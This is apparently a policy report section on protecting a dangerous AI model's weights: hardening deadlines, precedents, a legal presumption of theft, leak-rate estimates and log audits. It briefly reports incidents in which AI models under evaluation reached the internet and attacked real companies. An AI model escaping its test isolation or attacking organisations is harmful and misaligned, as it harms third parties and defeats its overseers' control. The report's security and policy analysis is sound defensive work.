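Model M's developer can do a lot while it waits for the slower work. The schedule below starts from the discovery in month 3. Its dates are illustrative, and no law or standard sets them.

| Time after discovery | Idle copies | Copies that serve users or researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Stop automatic deletion of logs; freeze copying | The same, with logged exceptions to keep the service running |
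| Day 3 | List backups, saved training versions and copies at partners | List every site, machine and partner that runs the model |
| Week 2 | Delete what nobody needs; encrypt the rest and move it to isolated storage | Limit access to the few people who keep the service running |
| Month 2 | Search storage and network records for copies missing from the list | Require a second person's approval; close routes for reading weights directly |
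| Months 6 to 12 | Bring any remaining storage site up to SL3 | Bring the last serving site up to SL3 |
| Years | SL4 or SL5 facilities, if the law requires them | The same |

The developer should preserve logs first, because many systems delete them automatically after a few weeks or months, and some records from month 0 may already be gone. It should copy the rest to storage that the engineers who handle the weights cannot alter, and do so before announcing the freeze. If an employee has been copying the weights, the announcement would warn him, and he might still be able to erase the evidence.

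Freezing all copying of the weights at once could interrupt a busy service, which loads them onto more machines as demand rises. Backup software also copies files every night. The developer therefore needs a short list of permitted kinds of copying and a record of each copy made under it.

Listing the copies is probably the hardest early step. Training software regularly saves the model so that a failed run can resume, and the later saved versions may be nearly as dangerous as the finished one. Engineers also make compressed versions that need less computing power. Outside testers or cloud partners may hold their own copies, and some copies may be on laptops, although Thiergart expected developers to confine weights increasingly to data centres. A company that already keeps the register of copies described in the EU's Code of Practice could finish this step in hours. A company without one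 will keep finding copies for weeks, so the schedule includes a second search in month 2.

If a partner such as a cloud company holds a copy of the weights, the developer can order its deletion only if their contract allows that. A law that binds only developers would therefore depend on what those contracts say. A better law would bind anyone who knowingly stores the weights.

Encryption can make deletion much faster. If the developer has encrypted each set of backups with a separate key, destroying that key makes every copy in the set unreadable at once, including tapes in a distant warehouse. Staff have to find and wipe each unencrypted backup. In both cases, they should first save an exact image of any machine that might show signs of an intruder, because rebuilding a server erases them.

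If Model M were stored at five sites and only two served users, the developer could remove the weights from the other three within a couple of weeks. The exposure window would formally stay open until month 9, but a thief would have two sites to attack instead of five and far fewer accounts to take over.

### Why weights in service take longer

An idle copy of the weights can stay encrypted in one place, with the key stored elsewhere. A model that serves users needs its weights in the memory of working chips, often at many sites, and engineers constantly update the surrounding software. Some chips can decrypt data inside a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read, but using that feature requires changing how the whole service runs.

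Limiting the speed of the connection is a useful backstop, but it is harder for a popular model, which needs a faster connection to serve its users. If Model M's weights fill one terabyte, a thief with an ordinary ten-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in about 13 minutes. If hardware capped the connection at one megabit per second, copying them would take about 93 days. At roughly four bytes per token, that cap allows about 31,000 tokens per second, enough to serve about 600 people at 50 tokens per second each. To serve 600,000 people from the same site, the developer would have to raise the cap a thousandfold, and the theft would take a little over two hours.

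Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing traffic by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the protected area. The developer could also spread its users over many sites with low traffic caps, but each site would then have a complete copy to guard. A law could reasonably set a deadline of weeks for idle copies and months for copies in service. A single deadline would either leave idle copies exposed longer than necessary or force every service to shut down.

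### Deadlines in other fields

American regulators have often set deadlines for security work on systems already in use. These deadlines vary widely, mostly depending on whether a ready-made fix exists.

| Rule | Work required | Time allowed | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA directive 22-01 (2021) | Fix software flaws that attackers are using | Two weeks by default; six months for flaws with identifiers from before 2021 | CISA adds the flaw to its public list |
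| CISA order on Ivanti products (2024) | Disconnect the products | About 48 hours | The order itself |
| CMMC, Level 2 | Finish the last outstanding requirements | 180 days | Conditional status after an assessment |
| NRC order after Fukushima (2012) | Prepare reactors for a long loss of power | Two refuelling cycles after the plant submits its plan, or the end of 2016 if earlier | The plan, with a fixed outer date |

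The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can impose short deadlines on federal agencies because it normally lists a flaw only when a clear remedy exists. In July 2025 it gave them one day to fix a flaw in Citrix network equipment. Its deadlines are a good precedent for the first steps with Model M, since freezing copies and preserving logs also require no new technology, but not for building SL3, where the developer has to assemble the remedy itself.

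The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks how American defence contractors protect sensitive government information. Level 2 has 110 requirements, worth different numbers of points. A contractor needs at least 88 of the 110 points to get conditional status, and then has 180 days to meet the remaining requirements. It generally cannot postpone the heavily weighted ones, and it must already have a written security plan and control over who enters the building. The 180 days therefore measure something different from RAND's lower estimate and do not directly support it.

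Contractors had much longer to do the whole job. About two years before the deadline, the defence department told them to implement essentially the same requirements "as soon as practical, but not later than December 31, 2017". Many still fell short, which is largely why the certification exists. A legislature that copied the 180 days without the 88-point minimum would require AI developers to do much more work in the same time.

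CISA also controls when its deadlines start. They run from the public listing of a flaw, so an agency cannot gain time by failing to notice it. Model M's developer, by contrast, runs the tests that start its own deadline. A statute could set the deadline to run from the first test result showing that the developer cannot rule out the dangerous capability, or from the regulator's notice to the developer, whichever comes first.

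### What should follow a missed deadline?

A fine is the usual answer, but it leaves the weights where they are. CISA's listings typically tell agencies to stop using a product if no fix is available, and the Ivanti order required them to disconnect it. The equivalent for weights is a default that takes effect automatically when a site misses its date:

- the developer moves the weights to a site that already meets SL3
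- if it has no such site, it takes the model out of service and keeps one encrypted copy on an isolated system
- if it does neither, the regulator can seek an order to delete the weights

Applying the default to each site separately would make it much easier to enforce. If one of Model M's five sites were late, the developer would lose the use of that site but could keep running the model at the other four. Switching the model off everywhere would punish customers for one late site, and a regulator might hesitate to do it when hospitals or public services depend on the model.

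As with OpenAI's pause over Astra, going offline helps only if the developer also deletes the weights from its less secure machines. A good rule would therefore require evidence of deletion, such as signed records that an inspector can compare with the list from day 3. The certification programme for defence contractors has a milder sanction. A contractor that misses the 180 days loses its conditional status and cannot win further contracts that require that level. This would have very little effect on an AI company that doesn't sell to the government.

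Harsh consequences would also put staff under pressure to describe unclear test results as reassuring, because finding a dangerous capability could mean losing a profitable product within months. Lighter penalties for developers that report early would help, as would letting the regulator start the clock on the deadline.

### Fixed dates or a reasonable time

Part of the case for a fixed date is competition. According to *A national AI security sprint*, a proposal by researchers behind RAND's 2024 report, published by IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank), a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. A common date puts the same burden on all of them. It also makes compliance easy to check and lets the security team ask for a budget with a date attached. Anthropic's old promise to act "promptly" gave outsiders no way to tell whether the company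 was late.

Supporters of a risk-based rule answer that developers differ too much for a single deadline. A company with two data centres and a model it doesn't sell can secure its weights long before a company with dozens of sites run by partners. Rushing can also create new risks, because moving weights means making another copy, and the team may fail to delete the old one. And a fixed deadline can become a target, so a developer that could finish in seven months takes 12.

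American chemical plants worked under a security programme that mixed the two until Congress let it lapse in July 2023. A plant had 60 days to report that it held a listed amount of a dangerous chemical. The government then sorted plants into risk tiers, and each plant proposed its own measures to meet a set of performance standards. Officials could not reject a plan merely because it lacked a particular measure. RAND has studied how compliance regimes lead companies to adopt security standards in industries including chemicals, nuclear power and health care.

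Much of the disagreement is about who can judge what is reasonable. A regulator with experienced inspectors can tell a real obstacle from an excuse, but a new one would mostly have to believe the developer, so fixed dates would suit it better. For AI, the sensible compromise is probably to fix dates for the steps every developer can take and require the rest as soon as practical, with an outer limit. Model M's developer would then have a day to preserve its logs and two weeks to isolate idle copies. It would have to bring each serving site up to SL3 as soon as practical, and all of them by month 15. The EU's staged measures could include such an outer date without changing the security they require.

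However, an outer limit of 12 months is too short for a developer that has prepared nothing to reach SL4 or SL5, because a shielded building or a new chip takes longer than that to produce. If the law required either level, the default after a missed deadline would apply almost every time, in effect banning use of the model until the developer could build a suitable site.

### Security before training

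Some people conclude that the duty has to begin before the weights exist. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to put reasonable technical, physical and administrative protections against unauthorised access in place before starting to train a covered model. These had to cover "advanced persistent threats", skilled attackers, often working for states, who stay hidden in a network for a long time. Developers would also have needed the ability to shut the model down promptly before training began. The bill initially covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million.

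Unlike a hardening deadline, a duty like this could remove the three months of exposure before Model M was found to be dangerous. It would also apply at a convenient time, when a developer is already choosing a data centre and buying chips for a large training run. Asking for more secure ones then costs far less than replacing them later. IFP similarly argues that, on a national scale, security should develop alongside dangerous capabilities.

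The main objection is again that strong security on every untested model slows research. SB 1047 tried to limit that burden by requiring only protections "appropriate in light of the risks" of the model. But developers can only forecast those risks before training, so Model M's developer could still have chosen SL2 in good faith, as it could under the EU's Code.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, for reasons that had little to do with protecting weights. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. The first objection applies to any rule that starts before training, when only a model's size, cost and purpose can be known. Such a rule could cover a small model trained specifically on pathogen data because of its purpose,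 but not a small general model that turns out to be good at biology.

Requiring preparation would cost less than requiring full protection. Before a large training run, a developer would have to keep a register of copies, encrypt every backup, hold contracts that let it recall weights from partners, and show where it would move the model if tests found it dangerous. Meanwhile, it could keep working under SL2. If Model M's developer had prepared like this, it could have moved the weights in the second week instead of rebuilding its sites over six months. Forecasts would still matter for SL5, because an SL5 site has to be built before weights can be moved there.

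### Who should pay for the strongest security?

The cost objection to SL3 is fairly weak. A company that spends more than $100 million on training a model can afford controls that ordinary federal systems already need, although a smaller developer may struggle to implement 262 of them. The objection is serious for SL5, because IFP estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. IFP also argues that companies would invest too little even if they could afford it, since most of the harm from a theft falls on other people. If a foreign state hid a flaw in a model for use in wartime, the developer's peacetime profits wouldn't suffer.

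The government could provide some things that a company cannot buy. Thiergart and colleagues note that only the government and its contractors have access to the strongest class of network encryption equipment and to a programme of trusted chip factories. Officials can also check intelligence records when they vet staff, and can tell a company which foreign agencies are targeting it. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, go further and argue that Washington must treat the security of these companies as its own national security responsibility.

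Government custody has risks of its own. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency, and criminals and states used them in attacks around the world. Companies may also fear that a government that guards their weights will want a say in who uses them. IFP proposes government-owned sites run in partnership with companies, as some American national laboratories are.

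A much smaller part of their plan comes closest to solving Model M's problem. They want the defence or energy department to begin with pilot sites that can run models but not train large ones. Besides testing the technology and serving government clients, these sites could act as "emergency" facilities for models whose importance becomes clear only after training. If a pilot site had been open in month 3 and had room, Model M's developer could have sent one encrypted copy there and deleted the rest within weeks. The developer would still have had to withdraw the model from most of its paying customers, because a pilot site could not serve them all.

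## Should the law presume that the weights were already exposed?

Moving Model M to a safer site protects only the copies that its developer still controls. Someone may have taken a copy while the weights were under SL2, and the developer may not know whether this happened. A legislature could respond with a presumption of exposure, a rule that treats the weights as possibly stolen until the developer shows otherwise. The developer would have to prepare for a stolen copy even without proof that one exists.

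### What the rule would have to specify

A presumption determines who loses when nobody knows whether the weights were stolen. Normally, a regulator that claims someone stole Model M would have to produce evidence. Under a rebuttable presumption, the developer would have to produce evidence that nobody did. Under a conclusive presumption, the developer's evidence wouldn't count. That would be simpler to apply, but developers would gain much less from encrypting their backups or keeping good records, because neither could change the legal result.

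The legislature would also have to choose which attackers the presumption covers. SL2 should already stop most opportunistic professionals, so for Model M it makes sense to presume exposure only to the additional attackers that SL3 is meant to stop, mainly criminal syndicates and insiders. A presumption that covered the best intelligence agencies would apply to almost every leading model. *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay by the former OpenAI policy researcher Brundage, notes that some companies admit they cannot yet stop sophisticated state attackers and that others don't even aim to. The wider presumption might well be true of some models, but a regulator could not use it to tell a neglected model from a well-protected one.

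The presumption should start in month 0, when the developer first stored the weights. If the dangerous ability came from later training, it should start when the developer saved the version that had it. For each site, the presumption would stop covering new thefts once the site reached SL3.

A developer could defeat the presumption by showing that nobody could have made a usable copy. It might prove that a backup was encrypted throughout and that the key never left a separate, secure device. Or it might prove that a site's connection was capped at one megabit per second from month 0, which is too slow for a thief to have finished copying the weights over it by the end of month 3. The developer would still have to show that no employee carried the file out on a disk. Where copying was possible, it would have to show that nobody did it, usually by auditing its access logs.

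### Precedents from health, defence and government networks

The US federal regulation *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (eCFR) already applies a rebuttable presumption to hospitals and health insurers. If someone acquires, sees, uses or discloses a patient's information in a way the privacy rules forbid, the law presumes a breach, with a few exceptions for innocent mistakes. The hospital or insurer must then notify the patient unless it shows a low probability that the information was compromised. Its risk assessment must cover at least four factors, which translate fairly well to weights.

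| Factor in the health rule | Equivalent question for Model M |
|---|---|
| Nature and extent of the information | Did the person reach the complete weights, or only a fragment or an early saved version? |
| Who used or received it | Was it an approved tester at another company, or an unknown intruder? |
| Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it | Did a copy leave the system, or did someone only open the folder? |
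| How far the risk has been reduced | Did the developer recover the only device that held the copy? |

The last factor would help an AI developer less than it helps a hospital. A clinic that receives the wrong patient's file by mistake has little reason to keep it, so its promise to destroy the file is fairly credible. A recipient's promise to delete Model M is much less credible, because the weights are so valuable.

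The presumption dates from 2013. Under the earlier rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2010), an incident counted as a breach only if it posed a "significant risk" of financial, reputational or other harm. A compliance firm's guide, Healthcare Compliance Pros' *Determining Breaches Under HIPAA Omnibus*, explains that some organisations had set the threshold for a breach much higher than the health department intended. AI developers would be tempted to do the same if they had to report a possible theft only when they judged the risk to be significant.

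The health rule also covers only "unsecured" information, meaning data that unauthorised people could read. A hospital that loses a properly encrypted laptop doesn't have to notify anyone. A similar exemption for weights would reward a developer for encrypting its idle copies in month 0, long before it knew whether the model was dangerous.

Defence contractors used to work under a blunter rule. In its manual for companies that hold classified material, the US Department of Defense ordered that any item they could not find within a reasonable time "shall be presumed to be lost until an investigation determines otherwise" (DoD, 2006). The current rule, eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, no longer contains that sentence, and in effect the presumption now does little more than start an investigation. The rule still requires a contractor to open an inquiry as soon as it receives a report of a security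 violation, and it refers to the "presumed loss" that the inquiry should examine. If the inquiry confirms a loss or a suspected compromise, the contractor must report it promptly, and the final report must give specific reasons for concluding that a compromise did or did not occur.

CISA went much further in December 2020. Attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had hidden a backdoor in Orion, a SolarWinds program that federal agencies used to monitor their networks. CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01* ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion immediately and report by noon the next day. After removing the attackers' accounts, they had to treat every machine Orion monitored as compromised and rebuild it from trusted sources.

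CISA replaced this blanket presumption after 24 days, on 6 January 2021, with rules that depended on evidence. An agency that had run an infected version could go back to using Orion if forensic analysis showed that the malware had only sent its first signals to the attackers, but it had to tell CISA how it had checked. An agency that found signs of further activity had to keep the machines that had run the infected software disconnected. An agency that could neither do forensic analysis nor search for known signs of the attack had to "assume breach", report it and find outside investigators.

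The revised directive is the most useful of these precedents for weights because it let an agency with good evidence clear itself but required one that could not investigate to act as if it had been compromised.

### Weak storage is not an incident

All of these rules respond to something that happened: someone saw a patient's file without permission, a document went missing, or attackers put a backdoor in software an agency had installed. Storing Model M under SL2 is not such an event. As far as its developer knows, nobody broke in or lost a disk. CISA may legally issue an emergency directive because of a vulnerability alone, but it issued the SolarWinds directive partly because attackers were already exploiting Orion.

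The rules on classified material treat weak storage separately from compromise. Contractors must report a change in their ability to protect classified material, or an emergency that leaves a site unable to protect it, but neither report implies that anyone took anything. An older Defense Department regulation, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), told investigators to ask whether information had been compromised and, if not, whether poor security practice could lead to a compromise later. eCFR's *Loss or possible compromise* requires anyone who knows of a possible compromise to report it immediately to a security officer. That requirement covers uncertain cases without presuming that a compromise occurred.

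Some discoveries about Model M would be close enough to the precedents to justify a presumption:

- the developer's list of copies includes one that nobody can find
- someone without permission reached the stored weights
- a site ran software that attackers are known to have infected

Without a discovery like these, the presumption would rest on statistics alone, which American courts might accept for some purposes. In *Usery*, the black lung case, the Supreme Court also upheld presumptions that linked years of work in a mine to the disease, requiring only a rational connection between the proven fact and the presumed one. It has been stricter in criminal cases, holding in *Leary v. United States* (1969) that the presumed fact must be more likely than not to follow from the proven one. Whether a court would accept a presumption of exposure therefore depends partly on how likely theft is.

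### How likely is a theft?

Nobody knows how often thieves copy weights from systems at SL2, but a simple formula shows how the risk grows with time. Let *r* be the leak rate, meaning the assumed chance per month that someone steals the weights at a given security level, and let *t* be the number of months. Divide the period into many very short intervals. The chance of a theft in each one is *r* times the length of the interval, and the chance of getting through all of them without a theft approaches exp(−*rt*) as the intervals get shorter. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

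*P* = 1 − exp(−*rt*).

At a leak rate of 2% a month, the chance that someone has stolen Model M by month 3 is 1 − exp(−0.06), or 5.8%. By month 9 it is 1 − exp(−0.18), or 16.5%. Adding 2% nine times would give 18%, which is slightly too high because it counts a second theft of the same weights as a new loss.

| Leak rate per month | Chance of theft by month 3 | By month 9 | By month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
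| 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.4% | 7.2% |
| 2% | 5.8% | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 13.9% | 36.2% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 25.9% | 59.3% | 77.7% |

At the slow end of RAND's range, Model M's last site would reach SL3 in month 15. The 2% monthly theft rate is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. A theft by month 9 is more likely than not only if the rate is above 7.7% a month. At 2%, the developer would have to leave the weights under SL2 for almost three years before a theft became more likely than not. At that rate, a presumption for every model like Model M would be wrong about five times in six, so it could not meet the standard in *Leary* for criminal cases.

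The formula also assumes a constant rate, which is unlikely to be quite right. Attackers will probably try harder once they hear that a model is dangerous, so the rate may rise after month 3. The rate also depends on how many sites hold the weights. If each of five sites has a leak rate of 0.4% a month, the total rate is 2% a month.

Expert judgement is a limited guide to the true rate of theft. RAND generally listed an attack method only if it found evidence that the method had worked in a real attack on some digital system, or if experts vouched for it. The list is good evidence that thieves have workable routes to the weights. But RAND's experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, and nobody can convert those scores into a monthly chance of theft without knowing how often attackers try.

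### What the public record shows

RAND counted two leaks. Meta's model spread online after the company shared it with outside researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed the other leak on an employee of one of its early customers. Neither was a break-in at a developer's data centre, and apparently nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which an outsider broke into a leading developer and copied the weights of a closed model.

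There is much better evidence that rivals want what the weights contain. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, so the companies would not have needed the weights. If anything, the accusation is mild evidence that they did not have them, since a company with the weights would have less reason to collect answers on a large scale. Brundage expects that distillation will sometimes be insufficient and that attackers will then still want the weights.

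The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has occurred. Spies keep their thefts secret, and a criminal may prefer to sell the weights privately. Brundage points out that a hacked company may suffer no financial or reputational harm if the public never finds out, and California's reporting rule would not require it to disclose a theft of weights before someone was hurt.

The developer may also fail to notice a theft. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson of Bloomberg report that Anthropic ran 141,006 cybersecurity evaluations of its Claude models, which should have had no internet access. Because of an error, in a handful of cases a model reached the internet and attacked real organisations. The break-ins went back to April 2026, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it audited its tests after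 OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, told the reporters that "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them". No one stole weights in these incidents, but they show that a well-funded developer can miss serious security failures in its own tests for months.

The leak-rate formula gives a rough idea of how little a lack of reported thefts proves. Suppose five developers each stored a leading model under SL2 for two years at a leak rate of 2% a month. Over those 120 months of storage, we would expect an average of 2.4 thefts. If every theft became public, the chance of hearing about none would be exp(−2.4), or 9%, so hearing about none would be good evidence that the true rate was lower. If only one theft in ten became public, the chance would be exp(−0.24), or 79%, so we should expect to hear about none even at the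 2% rate.

### Why presume exposure anyway?

Supporters of a presumption don't need to show that theft is likely, because one of the two possible mistakes is far worse than the other. If the authorities prepare for a stolen copy of Model M that doesn't exist, they waste money and attention. If they fail to prepare for one that does, a criminal group may use it to build a biological weapon before anyone has looked for it. A 16.5% chance of that justifies a good deal of preparation. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" across AI policy, in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable.

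A presumption would also stop developers from benefiting when they don't know whether their weights were stolen. Without one, a developer that deletes its logs after a month can truthfully tell a regulator that it knows of no theft, and the five-day deadline for an initial report under the EU's Code would never start. The developer controls the systems and decides which records to keep, so it can usually find out what happened far more easily than a regulator can. It seems fair for the developer to bear the consequences when its records are too poor to show whether a theft occurred.

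The American health rule has another safeguard against deliberate ignorance. It treats a hospital as having discovered a breach on the first day it would have known about it "by exercising reasonable diligence". It also treats the hospital as knowing whatever any employee or agent knew, except the person responsible for the breach. If ordinary monitoring would have revealed in month 2 that someone was copying Model M, a similar rule would start the reporting period then, even if nobody looked until month 10.

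### False alarms and weaker tests

Suppose a regulator received notices of presumed exposure for 12 models like Model M. At a leak rate of 2%, it should expect two real thefts and ten false alarms. Officials who couldn't tell which notices were real would have to spread their effort over all 12, and after a few quiet years they might start to ignore the notices. Customers and investors might also mistake a legal presumption for an official finding that the developer had lost control of its model.

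A developer can also rarely prove that nobody copied a file, so if the law demanded certainty, the presumption would be conclusive in practice. The health rule's "low probability" is a more realistic standard, but somebody has to decide what probability is low enough for a model that can help build a weapon. At a rate of 2% a month, the chance of theft passes 1% after about two weeks. If the legislature chose 1%, almost every developer in Model M's position would need strong evidence to clear itself.

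The presumption could also discourage the tests that reveal the danger. If evaluators find the capability in month 3, the law treats the model as possibly stolen, whereas if they miss it, the developer can keep selling the model as an ordinary product. Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management in AI is still voluntary. A developer that wanted to avoid the presumption could run the tests but give the model too little time or leave out the most revealing questions, and a regulator would struggle to distinguish this from an honest failure. The EU's requirement to test models with systemic risk reduces the problem but can't eliminate it.

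The strength of this incentive depends partly on the model's age. If a test in month 1 went badly, the presumption would cover only about one month of weak storage, so a company with a new model has some reason to test it early, before copies spread. A company that has kept an older model under SL2 for two years has reason to avoid testing, because after a bad result the presumption would cover 24 months, over which the chance of theft, at the same leak rate, was 38%. No AI law in force includes such a presumption, so its overall effect on testing is a guess.

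A legislature could make testing less of a disadvantage for the developer by not relying solely on the developer's own results. It could extend the presumption to any large model that the developer had failed to test properly by a set date. Anthropic's former policy treated inconclusive tests in a similar way. Independent evaluators could also run the tests. Both options would cost money and would probably burden small developers most.

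### A narrower presumption and a safe harbour

The revised SolarWinds directive suggests a narrower rule. If a model proved dangerous and its weights had been stored with weak security, the developer would have to investigate and report a possible exposure. It would have to presume exposure only if it found a concrete sign of trouble, such as a missing copy, or had no adequate way to check what had happened. The presumption could apply to one site at a time. If four of Model M's five sites had good records and the fifth had none for the first two months, the developer would have to presume exposure only at the fifth site during those months.

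Missing records would trigger the presumption even if the developer had deleted them lawfully. That is fair as long as the presumption leads only to precautions, not a fine, because the risk to the public is the same no matter why the records are missing.

The law could combine this with a safe harbour, which protects people from penalties if they meet certain conditions. A developer that reported the dangerous test result and the weights' full storage history within, say, two weeks could not be fined for weak storage that was lawful at the time, and plaintiffs suing it could not use the presumption as evidence of theft. The rule on classified material is a limited precedent. It notes that a contractor may not be liable for defaming an employee in a report that the government requires, but this protects the contractor from claims by the employee, not by the government.

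The same rule shows how a reporting system can discourage honesty. A contractor's final report must name the people primarily responsible, give their social security numbers, and list their earlier incidents and any disciplinary action against them. Under such a system, an engineer who had left a copy of Model M on an unprotected server might keep quiet, although the developer would need to know about the server to complete its list of copies. A safe harbour should therefore protect employees who admit careless mistakes, but not anyone who deliberately took the weights.

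Confidential reports would limit the damage to trust. A hospital has to notify the patients affected by a breach, and the local media if it involves more than 500 residents of a state, partly so that patients can protect themselves. Most people could do very little with the news that someone may have copied Model M, and a public announcement could warn the thief. Even the health rule lets officials delay a notice that would impede a criminal investigation or harm national security, for up to 30 days if they ask orally and for longer if they ask in writing.

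Companies might treat the safe harbour as permission to store weights carelessly and report later. The protection should therefore cover only the period before the developer discovered the capability, and only if the developer's storage met the law and its own published commitments at the time. A developer that destroyed logs after the discovery, or left a known copy out of its report, should lose the protection. The safe harbour should also not excuse a missed hardening deadline. Model M's developer could report promptly in month 3 and still face a fine if its last site reached SL3 late.

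## What can past access logs prove?

To overcome a presumption of exposure, a developer would usually need a look-back audit, which searches the access records from the exposure window for signs that someone copied the weights. For Model M, the audit would start in month 3 and cover the whole period since the developer first stored the weights. The value of a clean result depends mostly on which records still exist.

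### Which records matter

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Storage reads | Which account or program opened the weights, when, and how much it read | What happened after an approved machine had loaded them |
| Account activity | Logins, new permissions, use of decryption keys | Whether the account's owner was the person using it |
| Network traffic | How much data left a site, when, and to which address | The content, if the sender encrypted it; disks that someone carried out |
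| Physical entry | Whose badge opened a door; what the cameras recorded | Remote copying; borrowed badges |
| Partners' systems | Copies and logins at cloud companies and outside testers | Anything the partner did not record or won't share |

Storage records are the most direct evidence, and they work best for copies that nobody uses. An encrypted backup of Model M should go unread for months, so a single read in month 1 needs an explanation. Copies that serve users are harder to check because machines reload the weights whenever demand rises or a server restarts, so one more read is easy to overlook. Records of when the decryption keys were used can be more useful than records of the files. A thief who copies an encrypted file still needs the key, and far fewer people and programs use the key than read the file.

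Network records are the best evidence for ruling out a theft. Suppose Model M's weights fill one terabyte, and a compressed version that still works well fills 250 gigabytes. If a site sent less than 250 gigabytes in total to unapproved addresses between month 0 and month 3, nobody sent a complete copy to such an address from that site. This holds only if the records cover every connection out of the site, and someone could still have taken a copy out on a disk or sent it through an approved partner.

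Auditors learn most by comparing different kinds of records. If an engineer's account read the weights from an office desk on a day when the engineer's badge never opened the front door, auditors should investigate. The developer and its cloud company may each have seen activity that the other could not, so an audit limited to the developer's own systems can miss much of the evidence.

### Microsoft's stolen key

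The best-documented theft that a company's logs failed to explain is that of a Microsoft signing key. In May and June 2023, a group that investigators link to China read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group used the key, which Microsoft had created in 2016. The key let the group forge the digital passes that open an email account, and a separate flaw made the forged passes work on almost any Exchange Online account.

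The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion in mid-June, through an alert its staff had written. The alert relied on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence. The alert had given false alarms before, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft then traced the other victims, most of whom only it could have identified.

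Microsoft could not be certain when the group began reading email. The first known access was on 15 May, but the company normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have started earlier. It also never found out how or when the group obtained the key, which could have happened at any time over about seven years. Its investigators drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider stealing the key when it was created and a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption.

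In a September 2023 post, Microsoft said the group had probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when its software fails, after taking over an engineer's account in 2021. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) quotes the company's caveat: "Due to log retention policies, we don't have logs with specific evidence". Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of the key in any crash dump either, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, after the Cyber Safety Review Board had asked about it repeatedly. Nobody can tell whether the explanation is wrong or the evidence for it has gone.

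Microsoft also found no sign of an intrusion into its identity system, which issues the passes. A company could truthfully report such a finding as a clean audit, even though somebody had the key.

Model M's developer would be in a worse position than Microsoft, which learned of the theft because the group used the key on systems that Microsoft and its customers could monitor. A thief could run stolen weights without contacting the developer's systems, so records of the copying might be the only evidence.

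### Intruders who outlast the logs

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a later series of break-ins at American law firms, software companies and other businesses, which it attributes to suspected Chinese groups. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the intruders had gone undetected for 393 days on average. In many of these cases, too, the logs that could have shown how the intruders first got in had expired before the break-in was discovered. An intruder who entered the network of Model M's developer in month 0 and stayed undetected for that long would be found around month 13, four months after the last site reached SL3.

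Some of the records never existed because the intruders preferred network appliances and similar devices, which companies often leave out of their inventories and central logging. The intruders also used tools to hide how they had got in, and in several cases they removed their own software. Investigators could still find the removed software in backup images of the machines, so Model M's developer should save such images before it wipes anything.

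Intruders at one company installed new malware after the company had begun its investigation, and Yoder and colleagues concluded that the intruders were watching the response. Auditors should therefore work on a separate network that ordinary staff accounts can't reach.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, gives a much shorter median stay of 14 days across all intrusions. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Kutscher warns that companies keeping the usual 90 days of logs can't see how the longest intrusions began. The figures include only intrusions that somebody found, so the true stays may be longer.

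A short average stay by intruders would not justify keeping access logs for model weights for only a short time. An ordinary investigation starts when somebody notices an intruder, but Model M's audit starts with a test result, and by then a thief who came in month 0 may have left long ago. The records therefore have to reach back to month 0. Account and network records should ideally go back further, since an intruder may already have been inside when the developer first saved the weights.

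Late searches can still succeed. CyberScoop quotes Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, who had "no doubt" that companies searching for the same intruders would find evidence of them, including some past compromises. AI companies and the organizations their models attacked have also been slow to notice attacks. Avcioglu (2026) reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after its models had finished attacking Hugging Face. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) reports that two of the three companies that Anthropic's models breached had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

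### Copying by someone with permission

An insider can leave many records without raising an alarm. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access through his job to confidential designs for the computers on which Google trains and runs large AI models. Prosecutors alleged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* that he began uploading to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year.

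Google monitored and logged certain data transfers and kept logs of employees' activity, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment. But TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that the uploads set off no alarms. Ding had allegedly changed the format of the material so that Google's filter would not catch it. Prosecutors also alleged that in December 2023 he let another employee scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China, so an auditor relying on the door records would have wrongly concluded that he was at work in the United States.

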